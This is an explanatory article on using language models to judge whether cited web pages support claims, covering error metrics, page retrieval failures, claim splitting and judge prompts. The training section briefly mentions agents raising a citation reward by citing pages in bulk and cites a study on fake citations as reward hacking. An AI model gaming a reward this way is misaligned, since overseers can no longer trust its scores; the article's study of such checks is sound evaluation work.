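# Using a language model to judge whether a web page supports a claim: accuracy, cost and biases

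## What the judge is asked to decide, and how its answers are scored

A language model can read a claim alongside the text of a web page and judge whether the page supports it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), by Leung, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, which is used in calculus to approximate functions, is a finite sum of terms. The claim cites OpenStax's calculus textbook, which defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum. The verdict is therefore "unsupported", even though the page covers the right subject. The researchers planted errors of this kind in a long report and tested how well eight models caught them.

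A judge is a language model that decides whether a web page supports a claim. A claim is a statement that a reader can check on its own, usually one sentence or one fact taken from a longer answer.

### Support, and what it leaves out

A page supports a claim if it states or plainly implies everything that matters in the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation of a commercial checking service, gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975". The founders are right but the year is wrong, so the service treats the whole sentence as ungrounded, its word for unsupported.

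The usual test for "plainly implies" comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who call the property "attributable to identified sources". A statement s passes for a page P if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The test allows simple arithmetic. A passage with George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. A harder example adds up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is correct, but the passage never mentions that these three films make up the trilogy, and careful readers could disagree about whether they may use that knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues admit that the generic hearer is an idealisation. They told their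 annotators to be strict and to mark a statement "not fully attributable" if it had misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

The test also requires a claim that can be understood on its own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he is, or "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" without knowing when it was stated. Rashkin and colleagues therefore first asked annotators whether the statement was interpretable. They hid the source during this step because annotators who could see it tended to use it to fill in missing information.

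Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on how much text the judge sees at once. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, where one cited page covers the heart and another the cholesterol. Neither page alone supports the whole sentence, so a study will count it as unsupported if it checks the pages one at a time, but as supported if it combines them first.

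Whether a page supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". A page that doesn't address the Pope's religion does not support that statement. Similarly, one of Google's AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries above its search results) stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, but the cited pages named other sellers and never mentioned AXS. The claim may well be true, but those pages don't support it.

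A page can also support a false claim. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he came first among technology journalists. A day later, Google's summary listed him at the top of that field and cited the invented result. A judge given the blog post and the claim should answer "supported".

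*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) measures the gap between truth and support in 1,609 AI Overviews written in reply to factual quiz questions. Oumi, which sells tools for building checkers, used its own judge. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and also had every claim supported by the cited text. Part of that gap arises because correctness concerns only the answer to the question, whereas an overview fails on support if it contains even one unsupported aside. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

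Topical relevance is easy to confuse with support, since a page on the right subject looks like a good citation. Leung and colleagues had each pair of claim and page labelled for relevance and support. The cited page was relevant in 79.3% of pairs and supported the claim in 18.4%. They built the set to be hard, so the gap is not an estimate of how real systems behave, but it shows that a relevance check would have missed most of the unsupported claims in the set. The six models that drafted the labels also split more often over relevance (263 pairs) than over support (115), typically when a page had the right topic but the wrong facts.

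The judge decides whether the page supports the claim, not whether the page is credible. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the audit that identified the Coachella claim, found that the credibility of cited sites was largely independent of whether they supported the claims.

### Who uses judges, and why

The most visible use of these judges is in audits of AI search. Xu and colleagues had a single model check 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews against the cited pages, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) uses GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini-3 Flash for similar work. Judges also score research agents, which are programs that search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares such scores with the opinions of human researchers, and *Who is the Agent to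 Blame?* (2026) uses judges' verdicts to find where in an agent's work a citation mistake arose.

Other judges check the answer before anyone reads it. Google Cloud advertises a response time under half a second for its judge, short enough for a chatbot to check each reply and remove the sentences that fail.

In training, the judge's verdict becomes part of the reward, the number that reinforcement learning pushes a model to increase. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, break each training question into single-fact statements. The judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, first looks for the names that the agent has filled in, then decides whether the pages the agent cited fully support each completed statement. The citation part of the reward is the share of statements that are supported and also link up with the final answer. An agent receives it only when its final answer is correct.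 The team reads at most 20 cited addresses per answer, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing pages in bulk. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also has a citation reward, with 60% of the weight on judged content and 40% on structure. Its prompt counts a statement as fully supported when the snippet supports "most information" in it. This standard is looser than the one in *Chaining the Evidence*, and training gives the model an incentive to learn it.

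Human annotators could handle a single audit. Liu and colleagues paid annotators one dollar for each answer with citations, and an answer took about four minutes. At that rate, one pass over Xu and colleagues' 7,491 overviews would take roughly 500 hours and cost 7,500 dollars, which a university grant could cover. This estimate is low because the overviews averaged 13 claims and eight links each, Rashkin and colleagues wanted five opinions per item, and the annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* needed about ten minutes per task at 35 dollars an hour.

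The case for using a model is much stronger when checking is continuous. With the settings Zhang and colleagues report (2,234 questions, eight attempts at each, three rounds), training one agent produces up to 53,600 answers, and training cannot proceed until they are graded. A single answer can also require many checks. *MiniCheck* (2024) cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

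### From entailment models to prompted judges

The task is older than chatbots. Under the name of textual entailment, or natural language inference, researchers trained fairly small models to label pairs of texts: the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With a news article as the first text and a summary as the second, the same labels expose summaries that add things. *MiniCheck*, which also introduced the public benchmark LLM-AggreFact, writes the modern version as a function

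$$M(D, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Contradiction no longer has a label of its own. A page that denies the claim and a page that never mentions it both give 0, on the practical ground that outright contradictions were rare in the benchmark.

In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues defined what it means for a source to support a statement and wrote guidelines for human annotators. Nine trained annotators applied them to chatbot answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Two years later, Liu and colleagues applied the definition to commercial products. Their 34 annotators rated answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Readers were poor at spotting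 inaccurate citations. The engines whose answers they found most useful had the least accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines).

Automatic methods for replacing the human raters appeared around the same time. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes two of them, AutoAIS and AttrScore. AutoAIS uses an entailment model to give the rating that Rashkin and colleagues had asked people to give. AttrScore sorts citations into four classes instead of two. The current method uses a general-purpose language model without special training. The model receives the page, the claim and written instructions, and answers in words or in a fixed format.

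Entailment models are still used. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues entered a group of student-built methods in a contest for ranking report-writing systems. Their best entry ran an off-the-shelf entailment model on each report passage that had a citation, paired with the first document cited for it. It came first among the submissions, behind only the organisers' own system. The contest gave heavy weight to citation faithfulness, which must have helped.

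### The error table

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which people have assigned or at least reviewed. With two possible verdicts and two possible labels, every claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Gold label: supported | Gold label: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: supported** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false acceptance |
| **Verdict: unsupported** | false negative (FN), a false rejection | true negative (TN) |

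Each column yields an error rate:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that the judge calls supported. The false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it calls unsupported. Neither rate depends on how many claims of each kind are in the test set, as long as the difficulty of each kind stays the same.

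Accuracy, the most familiar summary, pools the columns, while balanced accuracy averages the success rates of the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the mean of the two error rates. Some papers instead report Youden's J, which is (2 × balanced accuracy) − 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

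F1 combines precision, the share of accepted claims that deserved it, with recall, the share of supported claims that the judge accepted. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 does not include true negatives. It also changes if "unsupported" is the positive class, because true negatives then take the place of true positives. Some papers average the two F1 scores and call the result macro-F1.

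Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement between judge and gold label, $p_o$, which is the same number as accuracy. It then subtracts $p_e$, the agreement to expect if the judge gave out the same number of each verdict at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = \frac{(TP+FP)(TP+FN) + (FN+TN)(FP+TN)}{N^2}$$

where N is the number of claims.

Suppose a test set holds 100 claims, 90 of them supported, which is a realistic mix for AI search. Judge A accepts every claim, so it gets 90 right and its accuracy is 90%. Its recall is 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. For kappa, chance agreement is (100 × 90 + 0 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

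Judge B reads the pages. It accepts 81 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 8 of the 10 unsupported ones. The last column of the table is for the same judge, with the same two error rates, on a set in which half the claims are supported.

| | Judge A, 90 of 100 supported | Judge B, 90 of 100 supported | Judge B, 50 of 100 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 90 / 10 / 0 / 0 | 81 / 2 / 9 / 8 | 45 / 10 / 5 / 40 |
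| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| F1 (supported) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| F1 (unsupported) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Judge A, which never looks at a page, scores higher than judge B on accuracy and on F1 for the supported class. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but judge B's kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.70 when only the mix of supported and unsupported pairs changes. Comparing kappas from benchmarks with different mixes therefore reveals little about the judges. F1 depends even more on the mix. Judge A's F1 of 0.95 would fall to 0.31 on a set like that of Leung and colleagues, where only 18.4% of the pairs are supported.

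In *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), Collot, Fraser and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, conclude from arguments of this kind that judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy led to the judge that best ranked a group of models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many judges were worse than a coin toss, and the margins among plausible judges could be quite different. The algebraic case for balanced accuracy does not depend on those error rates. The researchers also reject kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, which they consider irrelevant when the truth is known. That objection is weaker here because gold labels for support are themselves opinions. When Liu and colleagues had three people rate the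 same answers, pairwise agreement was above 82%, which is high but leaves room for reasonable disagreement.

Balanced accuracy also has drawbacks. In the set of 100 claims, one false acceptance lowers it by 5 percentage points and one false rejection by about half a point. This weighting suits an auditor looking for rare unsupported claims, but it may not suit a chatbot that deletes every sentence its judge rejects. The score also depends heavily on only ten unsupported claims. Correctly rejecting eight of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true rate of correct rejection.

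Leung and colleagues also measure pass-rate drift, the share of claims the judge accepts minus the share with a supported gold label. Judge A's drift is +10 points and judge B's is −7. A judge with zero drift can still miss many of the unsupported claims it is meant to find. If it wrongly accepts 5 of the 10 unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 supported ones, the errors cancel out and it reports the correct support rate of 90%.

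## Getting the page and the claim in front of the judge

Every wrong verdict is counted as the judge's mistake, but some result from steps that happen before the judge reads anything. Suppose a research agent's report contains three sentences, with a single link after the last: "The 2026 NFL Draft took place in Pittsburgh. It lasted three days. ESPN and ABC broadcast it." A program has to find the link, decide which sentences it is meant to support, download the page, separate the article from the menus and adverts, and cut or divide the text if it is too long. Any of these steps can lead the judge to call a sound citation "unsupported", and a few can lead it to call a bad one "supported".

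### From the link to the page text

Agents usually write reports in Markdown, a plain-text format for headings and links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), another study from PricewaterhouseCoopers, uses a parser instead of a language model to find the links. The parser removes code blocks, which can contain text that looks like citations, and builds a tree of the document's parts. It then collects numbered references, footnotes, inline links and bare web addresses from the tree, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three references.

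Deciding which words a link is meant to support is harder. The parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so all three sentences about the draft get the link. If the link leads to a television schedule, the page probably supports only the third. The judge will mark the other two as unsupported, although the agent may have cited the schedule only for the third. Attaching the link to the last sentence alone would leave the first two unchecked. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a language model to work out which citations belong to each sentence, and it leaves out tables. Google's AI Overviews are easier because Google attaches citations to whole paragraphs or bullet points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI Overviews on 3,611 medical questions, treats each paragraph or bullet point as one statement.

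Many downloads fail. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a large audit of citations, attempted 396,670 distinct addresses and retrieved 231,105 of them, or 58.3%. The usual causes were pages that need JavaScript to display, sites that block robots, and formats such as PDF. Forums failed most often and news sites least, so the pages that remained were not a fair sample of what the systems had cited. Agnoli and colleagues lost only 11.7% of cited pages, though from a different mix of sites. They tried up to six methods in turn:

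1. a direct request
2. the downloader in trafilatura, a text-extraction library
3. an automated browser that runs the page's scripts
4. the page's simplified mobile version
5. a proxy service that returns the page as text
6. the Internet Archive's copy

A failed download does more harm when the program doesn't detect it. A web server may return the status code 200, "OK", which signals success, but send a cookie notice or a test for robots instead of the page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) calls such cases silent fetch failures. If the judge receives a cookie notice, which contains nothing about the NFL, it returns "unsupported". *Verified Misguidance* guards against this by flagging text that is very short or matches known blocking messages.

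Letting the judge download the page itself is riskier than supplying the text. *PaperAsk* (2025) gave chatbots claims and the addresses of the scientific papers to check them against. When given three claim-paper pairs at a time, the chatbots failed in 12–18% of cases if they opened the papers through their own web interfaces, and in 1–3% if the researchers supplied the full text. Online, they tended to read the abstract first and open the rest only if the abstract seemed insufficient. They also retrieved pages nobody had asked for.

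Even a complete download may capture the wrong version of a page. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the judge found support for 89.0% of claims overall but only 48.2% in the climate category, where many searches were for the weather. Google had taken temperatures and forecasts from live feeds, and the numbers had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited pages hours or days later. The judge read the captured text correctly but reached the wrong verdicts about the citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* avoids this problem by judging each report against the text the agent retrieved, which it takes from the agent's logs, but an outside auditor of Google doesn't have such logs.

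The next step is to strip the page. Xu and colleagues use a program that keeps the main article and discards headers, footers and menus. Agnoli and colleagues point out that this also removes most bylines, "medically reviewed by" lines and update dates. A claim about who reviewed a page would then be judged unsupported, even if the original page named the reviewer. But if nothing is removed, a headline in a box of related stories could seem to support a claim that the article never makes.

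The simplest way to fit a long page into the judge's input is to cut it short. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, to check relevance. That is probably enough to identify a topic, but a judge checking for support would miss any broadcasters named after the cutoff.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) shows that truncating the evidence can change many of a judge's verdicts. It compares a system that searches a collection of research documents for each question with one that consults a wiki a model has compiled from them. The first version of the paper reported support for 40.2% of the wiki system's cited claims and 18.9% of the search system's. However, the scoring program had truncated the evidence for 128 of the search system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki system's. When the researchers rescored the 132 claims on full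 passages, with the same prompt and judge, 57 verdicts changed.

Splitting the text keeps all of it. Agnoli and colleagues' judge, a small open model from Oumi called HallOumi, reads each page in windows of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) that overlap by 200. A sentence passes if any window gives it a probability of support of at least 0.5. The method will wrongly reject a claim whose evidence lies in two distant windows, because the judge never sees both at once. It also gives an unsupported claim several chances to pass. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of unsupported claims per window, and its errors were independent, a page of ten windows (about 14,200 tokens) would produce a false acceptance rate of

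$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Errors on the same claim are probably correlated, which would make the real figure lower.

### When nobody can read the page

If the program could not read a page, the auditor has no evidence about whether that page supports the claim. Counting the claim as unsupported treats the auditor's failed download as an error by the system being audited. These mistakes are also systematic, because forums block robots more than news sites do. A search engine that cites forums would therefore score lower than one that cites newspapers, even if their sources supported their claims equally often.

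Some recent judges have a separate category for pages that could not be retrieved. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, uses the label "Error" for paywalls, robot tests and server failures. The judge's instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), which compares research reports, include the rule "Failed acquisition is not contradiction". A catch-all category can still mislead by mixing access failures with other cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge labelled 2.74% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable", and in 23.9% of those cases its written reasoning mentioned refused access. The paper treats this share as a minimum, because a keyword search cannot find cases in which the judge was refused access but did not mention it.

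Agnoli and colleagues call a statement "indeterminate" if no readable page supports it and at least one cited page could not be read. Of the 24,060 statements in their overviews, 12,175 were scorable and 2,618 were indeterminate, which is 17.7% of the statements that had citations. The rest could not be scored because 4,996 were factual statements without a citation and 4,271 were headings or conversational text.

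The judge found support for 5,735 statements, or 47.1% of the scorable ones. The rate would be 38.8% if the indeterminate statements all counted as unsupported, and 56.5% if they all counted as supported, so the treatment of unread pages can move the result by almost 18 percentage points. The rule also biases the 47.1% upwards, because a statement with one unreadable page counts as supported if another page backs it but is excluded if none does. Dropping every statement that has an unreadable page would remove this bias but would also shrink the sample.

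Xu and colleagues have no such category. They exclude pages on nine social platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, but keep the claims that may have come from them. If an overview takes a fact from a video and also cites two news articles, the judge is given only the articles and marks the fact as missing. The judge labelled 9,449 claims as contradicted or not mentioned, and 5,658 of them came from overviews that cited at least one social or video source. If those sources supported all 5,658, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is an extreme assumption, but 11.0% is better read as the top of a range than as an estimate. The audit also included 262 paywalled pages, and kept only the visible part of each, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. A claim drawn from further down may be wrongly labelled unsupported, though paywalled pages were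 under 1% of the total.

Onweller and colleagues score access separately from support. Their "Link Works" score is 1 if the address returns readable content and 0 if it does not. More than 94% of links worked for every commercial model they tested. Separate scores help readers see how much of a system's trouble comes from broken links. A dead link may still lower both scores, because the published procedure runs the support check on every pair and gives 0 when the facts are absent. For the open model Llama 4 Maverick, 80.8% of links worked and 34.3% of citations passed the support check. If every dead link also failed that check, the pass rate among working links would be 42.5%. The same correction raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate only from 48.5% to 51.5%.

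A link score of 0 does not prove that a model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that automated checks flag working pages when sites block robots or limit the number of requests. Many of the "forbidden" responses in the study came from publishers' sites, which suggests that the pages exist but block robots.

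### Turning an answer into claims

The answer also needs preparation. Claim extraction splits it into statements with one fact each and replaces pronouns with names. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" makes the second claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and a further step changes "He" to "Albert Einstein".

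Xu and colleagues give the job to a language model with a long list of rules. The model must leave out opinions, advice and vague trends, and it must keep attributions. If the overview reports John Smith as saying that a law would take effect in July 2026, the claim has to mention Smith. Without the attribution, the claim would be about the law itself, and a page that only quotes Smith may not support it. If the overview refers to "next month" and gives no date, the model must not guess one.

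Two annotators checked the 1,379 claims that the model extracted from 100 overviews and found 24 faulty, a precision of 98.3%. Twelve of these could not be understood on their own, eight were about the source rather than the world, and four contained more than one fact, but none misstated the overview. The model omitted facts far more often. The annotators counted 273 facts that appeared in no claim, which gives a recall of 83.2%, and 62 of the 100 overviews had at least one omission. In the paper's worked example, the overview lists ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters of the 2026 NFL Draft, but the extracted claims leave out ESPN.

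Missing facts leave the support rate unchanged only if the pages support them as often as they support the rest. About one fact in six is missing here. If those facts were unsupported twice as often as the others, the true unsupported share in Xu and colleagues' audit would be 12.9% instead of 11.0%. It could be as low as 9.2%, if the pages support every missing fact, or as high as 26%, if they support none. The audit also found 41.9% of overviews fully supported, and adding the missing facts could only lower that number.

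The size of a claim can change the support rate even when every verdict is right. A sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, scores 0 out of 1 when judged as a sentence and 3 out of 4 when judged as separate facts. Agnoli and colleagues pass a statement if at least half of its factual sentences pass. Support rates from studies with different units are therefore not comparable.

### Whether to split sentences

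An example from *MiniCheck* shows why splitting a claim should help. In a broadcast interview, an expert accepts that airlines cannot control the weather but insists that they can control labour problems. The summary says that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. The interview supports three of the four facts in that sentence but contradicts the fourth, that experts dispute the excuse about weather. A judge may overlook this error when it reads the whole sentence, but it has to address the fourth fact when given that fact alone. Splitting also shows an editor which part to correct.

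*MiniCheck* nevertheless found it unnecessary to split claims into separate facts. It tested this by dividing each of the benchmark's claims into facts, typically two to four, and accepting the claim only if every fact passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of checking about 13,000 claims rose from $107 to $212. Among the smaller checkers, AlignScore gained 1.1 points, the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 and SummaC-CV lost 3.3.

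*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent benefit from splitting text into separate facts, across inputs of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of supported sentences that contain four facts. Splitting has to catch enough additional unsupported sentences to make up for those errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes another difficulty, the conflict between isolating a fact and keeping the surrounding words that give it its meaning.

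Splitting may help more with longer claims. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker that combines several models and is sold by their own company. On summaries of news articles, many of them several sentences long, it got 15 claims right that one of its component models got wrong. Eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. That is a small number, but the result is consistent with *MiniCheck*'s if most of the benefit comes from splitting a paragraph into sentences and little from splitting a sentence into facts.

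Replacing pronouns changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the datasets where *MiniCheck* tried it, but made no difference to GPT-4's score. The researchers suggest that a model can often guess who "he" is because the claim and the document share a subject. They still consider the step necessary in general, and it matters for people as well as models. When *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret, agreement between the judge and human researchers on full support rose from 69% to 75%.

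### Several citations on one claim

When a claim has several links, as in Liu and colleagues' cycling example, the auditor needs a rule for combining the pages. *MiniCheck* judges each document separately and accepts the claim if any one of them supports it. With M again as the judge's verdict and D₁ to Dₙ as the documents, the rule is

$$\text{verdict}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

The alternative is to join the documents and ask once:

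$$\text{verdict}(c) = M(D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n,\; c)$$

The two rules can conflict in either direction. The first example in the table is invented, and the second is from Xu and colleagues, shortened to include only the film's date.

| Claim | What the pages state | Any single page suffices | Pages read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's new wing is larger than its original building | Page A: the new wing has 4,000 square metres. Page B: the original building has 3,200 | Unsupported | Supported |
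| Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | Netflix: 2024. The Hollywood Reporter: 2023 | Supported | Unsupported, because the sources conflict |

Splitting does not help with the museum claim, because it is already a single fact and the comparison needs both pages. With the film, the single-page rule ignores a contradiction that a careful reader would want to know about. Xu and colleagues, whose judge reads all the pages together, label such claims "ambiguous" and count them as unsupported, but these claims make up only 1.4% of the total. Results on LLM-AggreFact cannot show which rule is better, because its claims do not require evidence from several documents. *CompareDR* allows pages to support a claim jointly but tells the judge not to fill in missing premises, which seems closest to how a careful reader would use two sources.

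The choice of pages matters as much as the rule for combining them. Xu and colleagues give the judge every page cited anywhere in the overview, eight on average, so a claim with the wrong link still passes if the right page is cited elsewhere. Agnoli and colleagues use only the pages cited for the statement being checked. This may be one reason why Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of claims and Agnoli and colleagues for 47.1%, although the medical questions were also harder and the judges were different.

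### Longer documents

Reading pages together also makes the input longer. Hobbs and Hinson break down balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact by source document length. Readers A and B are two commercial models that GauntletScore consults, scored here on their own.

| Document length | Claims | Reader A | Reader B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 8,524 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
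| 200 to 399 words | 11,185 | 78.5% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| 400 to 799 words | 6,056 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| 800 words and over | 3,555 | 74.7% | 74.3% | 77.4% |

Accuracy is lower for long documents than for short ones, by 5.5 points for Reader A and 6.2 for Reader B. Length may not be the whole cause, because the average for each length band covers a different mix of datasets. It includes only the eight or nine, out of eleven, that have both supported and unsupported claims for documents of that length. Reader A scores 60.7% on the hardest dataset and 88.0% on the easiest, so swapping one for the other in an average of nine would change it by three points. The longest band starts at 800 words, and many web pages are much longer.

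*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models checked facts less accurately as the input grew, and that accuracy depended substantially on where the evidence appeared in the prompt. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that checkers trained on short passages behave differently on full documents, where names recur and related facts are far apart. Many of the small checkers in use accept only about 8,000 tokens, so they process only part of a long document.

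Length is less of an obstacle for large models. The chatbots in *PaperAsk* failed on only 1–3% of cases when they had the full text of scientific papers, which are longer than most web pages. Their main problem was getting the text. The position of the evidence also matters, so it may help to point the judge to the likely evidence while keeping the rest of the text. When Google's link marks a particular passage, Xu and colleagues give the judge that passage along with the full text of every page.

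## Wording the question and turning the answer into yes or no

Once the page text and the claim are ready, someone has to write the prompt, the instructions that tell the judge what to decide and how to answer. Leung and colleagues print the one they used for factual support. It has five parts:

1. a role, that of an expert fact-checker
2. the task, which is to decide whether the page supports the factual claims in the text
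3. points to consider: whether the specific facts, numbers and dates are on the page, whether they match or are consistent, and whether anything contradicts them
4. a scale, with 1 for supported and 0 for "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable"
5. the claim, the page's address and the page's text

The judge returns the score with a short rationale. For the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, the right score is 0.

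This claim is easy to judge because it directly contradicts the page. The prompt gives less guidance on other cases. It has no rule against relying on knowledge from training, and almost any large model has learned that a Taylor series is infinite, so a judge could reach the right verdict without reading the page. If the claim had correctly called the series infinite but cited a page about derivatives, a judge relying on that knowledge would wrongly accept it. The fact-checker role may encourage this, since fact-checkers usually decide whether something is true. The prompt also has no rule for a claim that is only partly right.

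Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a more explicit prompt for *Verifiable by Construction*, which tested how well 14 models back up medical answers with quotations from clinical guidelines. The judge must rely only on the quotation for support and use no outside knowledge. It is also given the question, which may describe the patient, but it can't count the question as evidence. A contradiction on one point outweighs support on all the others. If the judge is unsure between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

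A prompt also needs a rule for what the judge may infer. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, which checks claims against YouTube transcripts, allows judges to conclude that someone walking in the woods is hiking, but not to fill in a missing number or colour. Xu and colleagues add a rule that a claim is wrong if it swaps two values from the page, such as the prices of products X and Y.

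### Two labels or more

The simplest scale has two labels, supported and unsupported. A three-label scale adds partial support. Xu and colleagues use five labels and then merge them into two:

| Label | Claim | What the cited pages state | Counted as | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same | Supported | 84.6% |
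| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony | Supported | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is from 2024 | One page gives 2024, another 2023 | Unsupported | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | It loops around the Moon without entering orbit | Unsupported | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other sellers only | Unsupported | 7.0% |

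Counting "vague" as supported is debatable. The prompt's example of a vague claim is that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, where the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades" and neither states nor implies anything about the camera. The human annotators who checked the judge had a different definition, under which a vague claim can be inferred from the page. A claim that fits their definition should count as supported, but the iPhone claim should not. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the unsupported share from 11.0% to 15.4%.

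More labels help an auditor separate contradictions from omissions, but they also give judges more boundaries to disagree about. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* uses seven labels. In one of its examples, the claim is that the nail damage in a genetic disorder becomes less severe from the thumb to the other fingers, but according to the video it becomes less frequent. Given the same prompt, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 labelled it unverifiable and Grok 4.1 Fast labelled it supported.

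The "overstated" label, which covers claims that exaggerate certainty or scope, accounts for most of the difference between these judges. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 18.7% of claims, Gemini 6.0% and Grok 6.5%, and 60.3% of GPT-5.2's rejections used this label. Excluding "overstated" rejections, the three rates fall to 7.4%, 5.6% and 5.8%. This comparison is rough, because without that label the judges might have rejected some of the same claims under another. Still, a prompt that uses the label should define how much exaggeration counts as overstated.

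### Half-supported claims

One answer in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study recommends telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The attached quotation gives the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, and their judge labelled the claim partially supported.

A yes-or-no verdict on this claim depends on the rule for partial support. The quotation backs only part of the claim, so a strict rule, which requires full support, rejects it, while a lenient rule accepts it. A "most information" rule, like the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*'s training reward, would probably accept it too. If the source must back everything that matters, the claim should fail, because the starting week affects what the patient does.

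The same choice changes the results for whole models. The table counts claims that came with at least one accurate quotation.

| Model that wrote the answers | Full support | Partial support | No support or contradicted | Strict support rate | Lenient support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 445 | 117 | 1 | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 309 | 202 | 0 | 60.5% | 100.0% |
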